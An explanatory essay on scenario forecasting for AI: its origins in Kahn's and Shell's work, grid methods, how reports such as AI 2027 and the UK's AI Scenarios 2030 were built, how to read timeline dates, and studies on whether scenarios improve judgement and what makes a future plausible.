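# Why AI timelines feel plausible or implausible, and how scenario forecasts are received

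## What is a scenario forecast?

A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, with causes and usually dates. A scenario forecast is a scenario that its authors offer as a prediction or a best guess. Planners have long used scenarios to think about wars, oil prices and climate policy, and in recent years several groups have written them about artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows an invented company called OpenBrain from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to superhuman machines, and dates each step.

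After reading a story like that, a reader may not know whether its authors are claiming that the events will happen, could happen, or should happen. *AI 2027* is somewhat ambiguous on this point. Its introduction describes the story as the authors' "best guess" and also as "one of many possible futures", and the story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which cannot both come true. How to test the story fairly depends on which kind of claim it makes.

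### Three uses of a scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures research methods, sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. There is now a clear AI example of each type.

*AI 2027* is a prediction, since its stated "goal is predictive accuracy". The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explores what can happen. Its five futures range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. The office gives no likelihoods and wants civil servants to test policies against all five. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls its *AI 2040* (dated 9 July 2026 in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*) "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, governments hold back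 superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, until 2040.

These can fail in different ways. A prediction is wrong if events turn out otherwise. An exploratory set of five futures fails if the real future lies outside all five, or if its readers plan exactly as they would have done anyway, but not because four of the five never happened. A recommended future fails if it can't be reached, or if people would not want it once they had it. So "that won't happen" is a serious objection to *AI 2027* but nearly irrelevant to "Slow Burn".

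In practice, a single document can mix these uses. The plan in *AI 2040* rests on a forecast, because in the story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not predictions, but one of its key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. It makes more sense to classify each passage by the kind of claim it makes than to classify the whole publication.

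Some specialists would not count a predictive scenario as a scenario. *Scenario types and techniques* acknowledges that early developers of the method would have rejected this usage, but keeps it because it is common among practitioners. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and combined their shared elements into one. They define a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, prepared as part of a set of meaningful alternatives. *AI 2027* only partly meets the requirement for a set of alternatives, because it follows a single storyline until it splits in two near the end.

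### From nuclear war to the oil shock

The modern scenario began with the study of nuclear war, which offered almost no past cases. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy, in the late 1940s. The Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn* describes him as a physicist and mathematician who turned to the possible course and effects of nuclear war. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the film term "scenario" for Kahn's hypothetical stories after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", and Kahn reportedly liked it because it stressed making up a story or myth more than forecasting.

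Kahn's defence of scenarios in the Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios* includes most of the arguments people still make for them. He argued that a scenario forces an analyst to deal with details and dynamics that he could skip in an abstract discussion. It also shows how political, military and psychological factors interact, and it can serve as an artificial "case history" where real cases are scarce. Kahn answered the complaint that scenarios lose touch with reality by saying that nobody uses them to predict. He wanted scenarios to be plausible, but he warned against considering only the most plausible ones, since history often takes turns that observers would have found incredible. Kokotajlo and colleagues liken their task to predicting the course of a third world war, but unlike Kahn, they still try to make a prediction.

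Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe a second origin in France, where Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others were developing a similar practice at the same time. By their account, the Americans came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while the French asked what should happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both approaches but adopted neither, asking instead that a scenario be plausible. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report's estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

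Pierre Wack, the economist who ran much of that work, gives a first-hand account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). It starts with an early trial at Shell's French company, where his team crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four futures. These disappointed him because they combined uncertainties that everyone could already see and pointed to simplistic, conflicting strategies. The team then focused on the interests of each oil-producing country. Iran, for instance, would soon be using up its reserves faster than it found new oil, so it would want higher prices more than higher output.

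In September 1972, the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supply broke down in 1975, when a price agreement between producers and companies was due for renegotiation. In the second, there was enough energy. One story in the second family depended on what the team called three miracles: big discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to drain their fields for importers' benefit, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of the necessary finds in any one province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all provinces. The planners had written this story to show managers how much their usual outlook assumed.

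The embargo and the energy crisis came in the autumn of 1973. Shell's planners had anticipated the event but got the date wrong by about two years. They had also persuaded fewer people than they thought. Wack reports that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. He was an interested party writing more than a decade later, though this admission is unflattering to him.

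Shell's scenario team made what amounts to a forecast, although it presented it alongside alternatives. Wack writes that the disruption family of scenarios emerged as the most likely outcome, and that by 1973 his team regarded a disruption as certain, with only its timing, its size and people's reactions still open. Yet the exercise has a reputation as the model of scenario work that does not predict, and Wilkinson and Kupers present it that way.

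### The intuitive logics method

The approach that grew out of Shell is called "intuitive logics" because it relies on a group's reasoned judgement about causes rather than a computer model. In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the standard version into eight stages. Suppose a national employment agency has to decide which retraining courses to pay for, and wants to think about AI first.

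1. **Agenda.** The agency fixes the question (which office work will still need people?) and the horizon (2035).
2. **Driving forces.** Participants write down, first alone and then together, whatever could push the answer one way or another: the price of computing, how reliably AI finishes long jobs, liability law, customers' trust, the number of young people leaving school.
3. **Clusters.** The group sorts the notes by how they affect one another and names each cluster. Here it gets "AI ability", "permission to use it" and "labour supply".
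4. **Outcomes.** For each cluster it describes two outcomes that are extreme but still plausible.
5. **Impact and uncertainty.** It keeps the two factors that matter most and are hardest to call. Labour supply matters, but everyone who will leave school by 2035 is already alive, so the agency can put much the same figure into every story.
6. **Frame.** The extreme outcomes of the two surviving factors become the ends of two axes, which cross to make a grid.
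7. **Scope.** The group lists the broad features of the world in each of the four boxes.
8. **Storylines.** Sub-groups write the four narratives, with key events, their order and the reasons for them.

The agency might end up with something like this:

| | Law lets AI act alone | Law requires a person to sign off |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do whole office jobs** | *Empty desks*: firms stop hiring clerks, and the agency pays for courses in care work and trades | *The signatories*: a few licensed people check what machines produce, and the agency trains checkers |
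| **AI can do tasks but not whole jobs** | *Clean-up*: firms automate too early, errors pile up, and they hire people back to repair them | *Better tools*: office work changes slowly, and short courses are enough |

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises planners to take one box at a time, starting with how its two extremes interact and then adding the other drivers that affect the story indirectly. The agency would look for courses of action worth funding in several boxes, and for early signs of which box it is heading towards.

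None of the eight stages yields a probability. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes intuitive logics as a search for the limits of the possible that leaves likelihood aside, and contrasts it with two other schools that look for the most probable scenarios. The grid can therefore hide large differences in probability between scenarios shown in boxes of the same size. Suppose the agency thought there was a 70% chance that AI will do whole jobs and an independent 80% chance that the law will require a signature. "The signatories" would then have a probability of 56% and "Clean-up" one of 6%.

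Two axes also leave out a great deal. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) illustrate this in *Polyscene* with a model of conflict among six countries. The countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible combinations, whereas a workshop would usually settle on four themes. Their program generates every outcome that a limited number of events can reach.

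The grid is one of many scenario planning techniques, though it is so familiar that people often take it for the whole field. In *The current state of scenario development* (2007), Bishop, Hines and Collins counted 23 variations of technique in eight categories. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the grid was never core to Shell's practice, and that it became associated with the company because Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it as a consultant.

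### How the AI scenarios came about

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story without a grid, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and working out what would follow, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Then they threw that draft away and did it again. They drew on trend extrapolations, comments from more than 100 readers, and roughly 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a developing situation in assigned roles. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it engaging.

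The employment agency can write "Empty desks" without believing in it, because the scenario only has to fill a corner of the grid. In a chain, by contrast, each period has to be the authors' best guess given the one before, so a reader who rejects an early step has a reason to set aside much of what follows. A chain also follows one path in detail, so a reader learns little about the alternatives the authors passed over at each step.

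Both methods work forwards from the present. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns call this easier, "downhill" thinking, and warn that it tends to produce plausible but unsurprising stories, because people extend causal patterns they already know. As a remedy, they describe a backwards method, in which people start from an extreme result and work out what could have caused it. *AI 2027* works forwards and still reaches an outcome most readers would call surprising, partly because some of the trends it extends are steep, and partly because AI in the story speeds up the research that produces better AI.

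The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a third method. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five core scenarios that vary by whether automated research rapidly increases AI ability or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings, for ten in total. The two variables only organise the finished scenarios, though the result looks like the employment agency's grid with an extra box.

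To build the set, CFG listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, each phrased as something that either happens or does not, such as a binding international agreement to restrict the most advanced AI. These nine factors give 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. It judged, for example, that an AI arms race between the United States and China was unrealistic unless AI could already automate much of AI research. It also dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it dropped these because futures with misuse are more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered misuse-free futures unlikely.

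That last choice is reasonable for a planning tool. But because CFG did not select the ten endings by likelihood, the share that go badly is not an estimate of the chance of disaster. The same holds for the British scenarios, because a set picked for diversity will over-represent unusual futures. For the first edition, the Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties with two extremes each into 32 futures, removed the incoherent ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative.

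### Timelines, and what a date means

The dates in a scenario forecast are part of the prediction, whereas those in a planning scenario mostly keep the story coherent. Readers need a few forecasting terms to interpret the dates in a scenario forecast.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People often quote a single year, but a timeline is properly a spread of probability over many years, including some chance that AI never reaches that level. Most forecasts use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. That wording is loose, and the exact definition can move the date by years. In the middle range of the British scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, while in the top range it outperforms expert humans at virtually all of them. A forecaster could consistently expect the first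 in 2028 and the second in 2035, and two forecasters who seem to disagree about AGI may only be using different definitions.

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superior AI within months or a few years. Its speed is a separate question from the timeline, because AGI could arrive early or late and improve slowly or quickly afterwards. Definitions vary here too. CFG's "discontinuous take-off" is far stricter, requiring a leading developer to go from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month.

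Two different years can both sum up the same timeline. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Take an invented forecaster who gives these chances for AGI:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
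| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the forecaster gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving then. The cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030, three years after the mode. They differ because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive much later, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later without moving the peak. If the forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving, the forecast has no average date.

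A scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the mode, or single most likely year, is a natural choice for people who want to tell the most likely version. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose it for *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later, so they had thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

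Summary dates can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and the invented forecaster has learned nothing else. The remaining 80 points of probability must now be scaled up to 100, so each year's share grows by a quarter: 2028 goes from 15% to about 19%, 2029 from 12% to 15%, and 2030 from 10% to 12.5%. Those three years add up to a little over 46%, so the median moves past 2030. A journalist would report that the forecaster had pushed back the date, although the forecaster's beliefs about the relative likelihood of the later years have not changed.

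An uneventful 2027 would not show that the 20% was wrong, since the forecaster gave that result an 80% chance. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the events they call 20% likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and AGI will arrive at most once. The nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on smaller questions that have already been settled. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND. Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier AI scenario in August 2021. By the group's own account, he got many things wrong in it but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

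## Does working through scenarios improve judgement?

Planners write scenarios because they expect the work to change how people think. After writing four stories about 2035, a group should be able to picture more futures than the one it first expected, and notice where its plan depends on something that may not happen. It should also become less overconfident, which in forecasting usually means no longer giving ranges too narrow to contain what later happens. Researchers have tested some of these effects since the 1980s, often on students, with conflicting results.

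### Testing a policy by writing the story

Most of that research concerns confidence and accuracy, with little on whether scenarios expose gaps in a plan, a use that matters a good deal to people who write about AI policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) argues that anyone proposing a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company in the story has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

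The group expects many proposals to fail. A call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may turn out to contain little beyond approval of democracy. A retraining scheme for displaced office workers relies on an analogy with earlier technologies, but the analogy fails once AI can also do the new jobs. "Beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what the United States would do with a year's lead. An international agreement may survive only because its author forgot that countries previously racing each other will look for ways out of it.

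The best example comes from the AI Futures Project's drafting of its policy scenario, *AI 2040*. The group wanted the United States and China in the scenario to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. It went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the technology, and it changed its current policy priorities to match. When the group published the scenario, it described working things out step by step, without leaning on high-level abstractions, as the whole point.

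The result of such a test depends on which scenario the writer picks. Laws that make AI developers liable for harm do little in *AI 2027*, where the decisive choice falls to a company that doubts whether its own AI is safe and has a Chinese rival two months behind. They might do a lot in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI and the courts still work. The AI Futures Project accepts this and suggests that people who favour a modest policy find a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their main story to reach it. This is sensible advice, but writing the scenario does not show how likely it is.

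The group treats a workable scenario as a minimum requirement for a policy, like the blueprint a builder must submit with a bid. A policy that meets this requirement may still be bad. The group also admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. Readers can't tell from a story which parts the writer is sure of, and debate can get stuck on details that don't matter. A busy official can read a list of principles faster. Writers may become more confident while staying confused about whatever they glossed over, and they may overrate the chance of a future because they have spent months imagining it. To address these problems, the group proposes notes and supplements, outside reviewers, and several scenarios with different starting points.

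One reader objected in the comments that governments do not reliably follow their interests, citing tariffs and export controls that seemed to depend on a leader's whim. The post already accounts for this in part by allowing actors to behave against their own interests if the writer explains why. But this exception weakens the test if a writer can use it to explain any behaviour.

The group offers an argument with examples, but does not compare proposals drafted with and without a scenario. A hostile reviewer might have spotted the missing technology just as quickly. The argument is still fairly convincing for this narrow purpose, because a gap such as "this treaty needs inspectors and there are none" is a fault in the plan however likely or unlikely the scenario is.

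### What scenarios do to confidence

Two studies from the 1990s gave opposite answers on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) reported two experiments in which business students estimated ranges for quantities connected with a strategic issue of their own choosing, such as a profit margin or a market share. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts reaching five decades ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

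Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point to two differences that might explain the conflicting results. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two teams also measured different things, and a student can widen the range around next year's market share while feeling surer of understanding the market.

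Another explanation is that the effect depends on who writes the scenarios. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) reviewed this work in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* and noticed that confidence fell when participants wrote their own alternative scenarios and rose when researchers supplied them. People may find their own alternatives more plausible and relevant. The pattern rests on only five studies, which also differed in other ways. If it holds, people who write several AI scenarios may become less confident in their forecasts, while people who read them may become more confident.

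Phadnis and colleagues studied how experienced people respond to scenarios when the decisions are real. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies picked the participants for their knowledge, and many were company owners, transport executives or public planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed what it implied and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. The experts then answered the original questions again, and a third time after hearing from the other groups.

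Participants changed 55% of 343 judgements during the first workshop and 69% of 285 during the second. Increases and decreases in individuals' confidence roughly balanced out. In the first workshop, the spread of answers across confidence levels did not change significantly. In the second, average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

The totals are weaker evidence of an effect than they appear. "Changed" could mean a switch from yes to no or a small move on the confidence scale, and some people would give a slightly different answer a few days later without any workshop. The first workshop used a four-point scale and the second a seven-point one, and that difference alone might explain why more answers changed in the second. The researchers could not include a control group because the agencies wanted every expert's advice.

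The direction of the changes is better evidence, because the experts were assigned scenarios at random. In the second workshop, after the experts had worked with only their own scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable when the group had rated the investment useful in that future, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When the group had rated the investment wasteful, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

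This result may partly reflect real learning, since an expert who works through a future of, say, heavy regional trade may discover a use for a railway that they had missed. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so being given one was no evidence that it would happen. To the extent that experts recommended an investment because it suited their scenario, chance influenced their advice about the next 30 years. Anyone who reads only one scenario forecast runs the same risk, which the workshop guarded against by having experts hear from the other groups after lunch.

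### When every outcome becomes more likely

A forecaster who raises the probability of one outcome has to lower the probability of others, because the total can't exceed 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring the predictions of political experts, tested whether experts do this when they work through scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported the results of exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and on the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the various Canadian outcomes added up to 158%.

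Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so their probabilities should still have added up to 100%. As the experts pictured each path, they judged it more likely without lowering their estimates for the others by the same amount. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect grew with the amount of detail and was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

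That last point means that a forecaster can't fix the error by scaling the numbers back down. Suppose an expert begins with an 80% chance that Canada holds together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. The expert then imagines Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario and Alberta turning to the United States. The expert now puts the chance of holding together at 78%, but the chances of the different kinds of break-up add up to 80%, for a total of 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 gives 49% and 51%. These add up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up has more than doubled even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

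Tetlock sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters in most of his research, but they did worse in the scenario exercises, and foxes who specialised in the country at hand did worst of all. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock pointed out the faulty sums, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions suggested by the scenarios. Caplan says the exercise made forecasts less accurate, because people raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. This more cautious reading is better, because the exercises covered only two countries, and the same forecasts would have looked more accurate if Canada had broken up.

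Schoemaker and Tetlock may have observed the same effect in different people. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one set of biases to counteract another. People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, which is known as the conjunction fallacy, so a detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it should. This may usefully correct the estimate of someone who had hardly considered the outcome. If the right figure is 10%, a story that moves a manager from 1% to 8% has helped, but one that moves an open-minded specialist from 10% to 25% has done harm. Both estimates rise, and neither person can tell from the exercise when theirs has risen too far.

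Checking the total at least catches the error, but only when the outcomes exclude one another. The Government Office for Science says that its five AI futures for 2030 are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each. Someone could therefore give each of them a 40% chance, for a total of 200%, without contradicting themselves.

### What scenarios do to accuracy

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test, in which trainers warned people about this mistake. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned participants to scenario training,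 probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that it included looking for the driving forces behind events and thinking through best and worst cases. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

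The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.50. For questions that stayed open at least a month, the average scores in the first year were:

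| Group | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training, and neither difference is easily explained by chance. In the table, people with scenario training have a clear lead in the first week, but it disappears by the middle of the time a question was open. That would make sense if the training mainly helped people think of possibilities before the news narrowed them down, though individual cells in the table are noisy. Probability training still gave an advantage in the middle weeks. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the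 methods that had worked best and dropped scenario training.

This is the best evidence that teaching people to think in scenarios can improve prediction, because it combines random assignment, hundreds of people and real outcomes. The test also built a good deal of probability into the scenario thinking. Participants did not write long narratives, and the organisers set the possible answers to each question in advance. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Someone forecasting AI ten years ahead gets little of the steady news that helped everyone in the contest improve.

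Giving people finished scenarios, without training in how to weigh them, has had worse results. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students forecast demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the past 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs. The others also got an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version.

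The researchers generated the sales figures as random movement around a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best possible forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 16.9 units. Students with mild scenarios missed by 24.3 and those with strong ones by 23.4. A standard forecasting program, given the same 20 weeks, missed by 10.7. The students with scenarios also made worse decisions about how many units to produce.

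People who extend a graph by eye tend to give the latest point too much weight, and the scenarios seem to have made this worse, even though each student was given both an optimistic and a pessimistic one. If last week's sales were high, say 150, the optimistic scenario fitted what the student had just seen, so the student believed it, discounted the pessimistic one and forecast too high. After a bad week, students believed the pessimistic scenario instead and forecast too low.

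The scenarios also didn't reduce overconfidence. Goodwin and colleagues asked the students how likely sales were to fall within 5% of their forecast, and used the answers to calculate how much variation each student expected. The true standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the erratic ones. The students' answers implied about 5 or 6 units for both kinds, with or without scenarios.

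The experiment was designed so that the scenarios could not help. The stories held no information about the next week's sales, so students would have done best to ignore them. A scenario that describes a real cause, such as Shell's point that Iran would soon run through its reserves, might be useful alongside a graph. But the students could not tell from reading the stories that they were useless, and readers of real scenarios often have no better way to check.

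Wishes can also influence predictions, as last week's sales did. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to describe how they would finish a piece of coursework in the best case, the worst case or realistically, and then to predict when they would actually finish. The worst-case stories contained about six setbacks each, while the realistic ones contained fewer than one on average. The final predictions hardly differed, with students expecting to finish between about 1.1 and 1.5 days before the deadline whichever story they had written. On average they finished almost exactly on the deadline, and 20% finished late, though none had expected to.

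Both the students and independent raters gave the students' worst-case scenarios low ratings for plausibility, which could justify ignoring them. But in a later experiment, making a pessimistic scenario more plausible did not give it more influence over people's predictions about their own work, though people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's. Relying on the worst case alone would not have helped, because the dates in those scenarios were about as far too late as the optimistic dates were too early. In this case the scenarios failed because the people who wrote them would not apply them to themselves.

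### Better plans without better forecasts

A scenario exercise can be useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's probability estimates. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. Planning needs the first three skills. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, written for a research programme at Convergence Analysis, applies the same distinction to AI. It starts from the view that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions, and concludes that people working on AI governance should also compare strategies across several plausible futures.

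There is some evidence that scenarios change plans. In their third workshop, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts at a federal agency how it should invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ran from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of recommendations for specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Phadnis and colleagues also mention an experiment by Meissner and Wulf (2013), in which students who used scenarios were less swayed by how a problem was worded and thought their own decisions were better. An earlier field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but that may be because successful firms are more likely to pay for it.

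More flexible plans are not always better, because flexibility costs money. For example, a port might be able to build an ordinary berth for £100 million or an adaptable one for £110 million. If trade shifts to a different kind of cargo, the ordinary berth will need a £40 million conversion and the adaptable one will not. The extra £10 million is worth paying only if the chance of a shift is above 25%. A workshop that raises the possibility helps a port that had never considered it, because the managers now know they have a choice to make. But if the true chance is 15%, and two days spent imagining the new cargo leave the managers feeling that it is 30%, they will choose the adaptable berth when the ordinary one would have been the better choice, and they will probably still consider the workshop a success.

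So planners can put off estimating probabilities for longer than forecasters can, but not forever. Some options do well in every scenario, and a planner can choose those without knowing the odds. But most real choices involve giving something up in one future to gain in another. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* makes the general point: "Every policy and strategy is a claim about how the future will transpire." If an agency uses the British AI scenarios to compare two policies and finds that each does better in some of the five futures, it still has to estimate which of those futures are likely.

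## What do people judge when they call a future plausible?

Scenario planners usually ask whether a future is plausible, and many deliberately avoid asking how likely it is. A person may call any number of mutually exclusive outcomes plausible, even though their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. *Optimizing climate change communication* gives the example of someone who finds it plausible that a changing climate killed the dinosaurs and also plausible that an asteroid did. It says that such judgements violate basic rules of probability. That goes too far, because both causes may have been at work, and because someone who calls both explanations plausible hasn't said how likely either one is, let alone that each is more than 50% likely.

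Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, notes that researchers treat plausibility as a necessary quality of a scenario but don't agree on what it means. Abdelwahed and colleagues start from a broad definition, under which a scenario is plausible if it can occur. A future in which every leading AI company goes bankrupt next Tuesday would meet that definition. It would probably not meet the stricter one that Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) use in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, which requires enough evidence to consider the scenario "occurrable".

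Abdelwahed and colleagues add three conditions. Each action in the story must serve a goal of whoever takes it, each event must be causally linked to the rest, and the plot must not loop. A cartel may be able to impose an embargo, for example, but the story must also give it a reason to. They point out that these conditions are only as reliable as the goals the analyst assigns. Two analysts who disagree about what the Chinese government wants could apply the same test to the same AI scenario and get opposite answers.

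### Why planners prefer the word

The usual argument against using probability to judge futures is that people can assign probabilities only to outcomes they have thought of, and that they base them on what they already know. They may therefore give a very low probability to a future they know little about and stop discussing it. Planners hope that asking for "plausible" futures will get people to consider both the futures they would have missed and the ones they would have dismissed.

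A forecaster could reply that a low probability is no reason to ignore a future. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire this year at one in a thousand still buys insurance. The forecaster could also reserve, say, 15% for "something I haven't thought of", so that the listed futures don't add up to 100%. This is a weaker reply, because it doesn't tell a planner what to prepare for.

So the planners' claim makes most sense as a psychological one, that people who look for plausible futures will come up with more extreme ones than people who look for probable futures. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) argue that the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as opposing approaches and combine them in new ways. Whether using the word "plausible" instead of "probable" changes what people imagine depends on how they judge plausibility.

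### How a story fits what a person knows

Connell and Keane (2006) give the most exact account in *A Model of Plausibility*. They propose that people first build a mental picture of a story, filling its gaps from what they know, and then assess how well the picture fits that knowledge. In their account, a story is more plausible when many separate pieces of knowledge support the link between its events, and less plausible when the explanation is long and complicated or when the reader has to assume something the story doesn't mention.

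Connell and Keane turned this account into a computer program that rates two-sentence stories from 0 to 10. Given "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled", the program searches its stored knowledge of the conditions under which things happen for every route from the first sentence to the second. The hounds may be growling because they are hunting the fox, since dogs are predators and foxes are prey, or because they are in pain. They may also be growling at some other creature, but the program marks that route as hypothetical because no other creature appears in the story. The rating rises with the number of routes, though each extra one adds less than the last, and falls as the routes get longer or more hypothetical.

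The program's ratings can be compared with people's for four stories that all begin "The waitress dropped the cup":

| Second sentence | Routes found | Average conditions per route | Routes that assume nothing extra | Program's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate. | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened. | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
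| The cup floated. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

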